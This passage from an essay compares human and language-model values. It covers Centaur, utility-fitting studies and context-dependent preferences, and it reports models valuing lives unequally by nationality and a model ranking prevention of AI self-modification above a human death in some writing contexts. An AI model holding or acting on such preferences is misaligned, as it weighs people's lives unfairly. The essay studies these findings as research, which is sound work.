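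Even a completely general direction from good to bad wouldn't make goodness a simple idea, because its single number only points to a concept that the model stores elsewhere. This was the objection behind the comparison with a number for elephants, and the reader who had made the inference accepted it. He agreed that the concept itself must lie in the connections that the direction activates. But he argued that a decent approximation of goodness must take up less than 8 gigabytes, because some of these models have 8 billion connections and fit everything they have learned into that space. The argument is sound, but it still allows for a complex concept, since 8 gigabytes can hold the text of thousands of novels. He also guessed, without data, that fewer than ten directions would explain most of the variation in people's judgments of how good different acts are.

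But the pointer objection is about simplicity, and a complicated concept can still be a single concept, as "elephant" is. A bigger problem for the unified view is that honesty and loyalty are both at the good end of the scale. When a friend inflates his mileage claim, Ruth has to choose between honesty and loyalty, and knowing that both are good doesn't help her choose.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

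In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model built to predict what people do. They made it by further training a language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, and it made useful predictions about some new experiments. Binz and colleagues saw Centaur as a step towards a unified model of human cognition.

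Critics doubt that accurate prediction shows this much. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and the same approach could model data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs could rate a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent.

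Centaur's success provides equally little evidence about whether people have stable values. In the Las Vegas experiment, most players put a higher price on the riskier bet, whichever one they had chosen. A model that had learned this pattern could predict prices well just by detecting that the experimenter was asking for a price, without any information about what a particular player valued. The construction view is therefore compatible with very accurate predictions, provided that the model has learned how people respond to each kind of question.

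To find evidence of stable values, researchers would have to follow the same people across experiments. They could predict a person's choices in one experiment from its instructions alone, then check whether adding that person's choices from another experiment improves the predictions. Frey and colleagues' data on risk would suit this test. They found weak correlations between tasks and questionnaires, which suggests that the improvement would often be small.

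### Whether models have stable values of their own

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs. The list of 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another's. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

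Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop real value systems, some of them disturbing. For example, the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The researchers found that these preferences persisted when they reworded or translated the questions, but they didn't vary the task the model was doing when it made its choices.

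Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the context, using five models and 50 outcomes. Each model chose between outcomes with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A model's rankings in different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing school essays, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

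The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Much of the 0.96 probably comes from easy comparisons, such as between saving a life and owing money, and context mattered more in closer ones. A model can also avoid circular preferences within each context but rank outcomes differently across contexts, as the context-indexed view would predict for a person. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest was the least, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove the effect.

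Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether a task changed a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expected. A model writing a Reddit post, for example, may be predicting what people on Reddit would say, in which case its answers reflect its view of people rather than its own preferences. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a model as a diverse population rather than as one respondent, because it learned from the writing of so many people. On this account, the model has a stable core, but what it expresses also depends on the setting and on how it reasons.

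*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that models under pressure gave less priority to pleasure and exploration and more to security and achieving goals. Describing a value negatively shifted some priorities, while others changed less. Self-direction changed little when described negatively but lost priority under pressure, so a value that seems stable in one test may change in another.

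Developers' attempts to make good conduct carry over to new situations offer some evidence about when it does. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), the models then almost stopped misbehaving when they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act, and why, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. Ruthenis would expect something similar of a person, because a general reason can apply immediately in situations where a habit has never been rewarded.

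However, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour in only a narrow range of contexts. The order of training may matter too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that had reached similar preferences by different routes. Whether later training had already changed the preferences a model learned first affected how easily further changes to its internal connections altered its current preferences. Models that give the same answers can therefore respond differently to the same new training.

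### Reasoning from models back to people

People's values are only one possible source of a structure that several models share. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models have similar utilities because they learned from overlapping text. That could happen even if no single writer had consistent values, because a model can learn an average that describes nobody. Ordinary language may also make values look more unified than they are. People use the word "bad" for faulty code, false medical advice and cruelty, so a model could learn to group these together from the vocabulary alone.

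Raters' instructions can have a similar effect. If a company tells all its raters to reward helpful replies, its reward models will score helpfulness similarly, but that similarity may only reflect the company's instructions. The training method also matters. A reward model that gives each reply one number always produces a single ranking, as when one merged Ruth's preferences at home and at work. The method Mazeika and colleagues used treats leftover inconsistencies as random variation, which can hide a regular effect of context.

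A fairer test would start every model from the same language model, train it on choices from one context and test it on choices from another. Researchers could train one copy on Ruth's choices at home and other copies on strangers' choices at home, then test how well each copy predicts what Ruth does at work. If the copy trained on Ruth's choices did no better than the others, her choices at home would have revealed nothing distinctive about her values at work. If it did better, the researchers would still have to rule out explanations other than her values, such as her income, her vocabulary or anything else about her that stays the same in both places.
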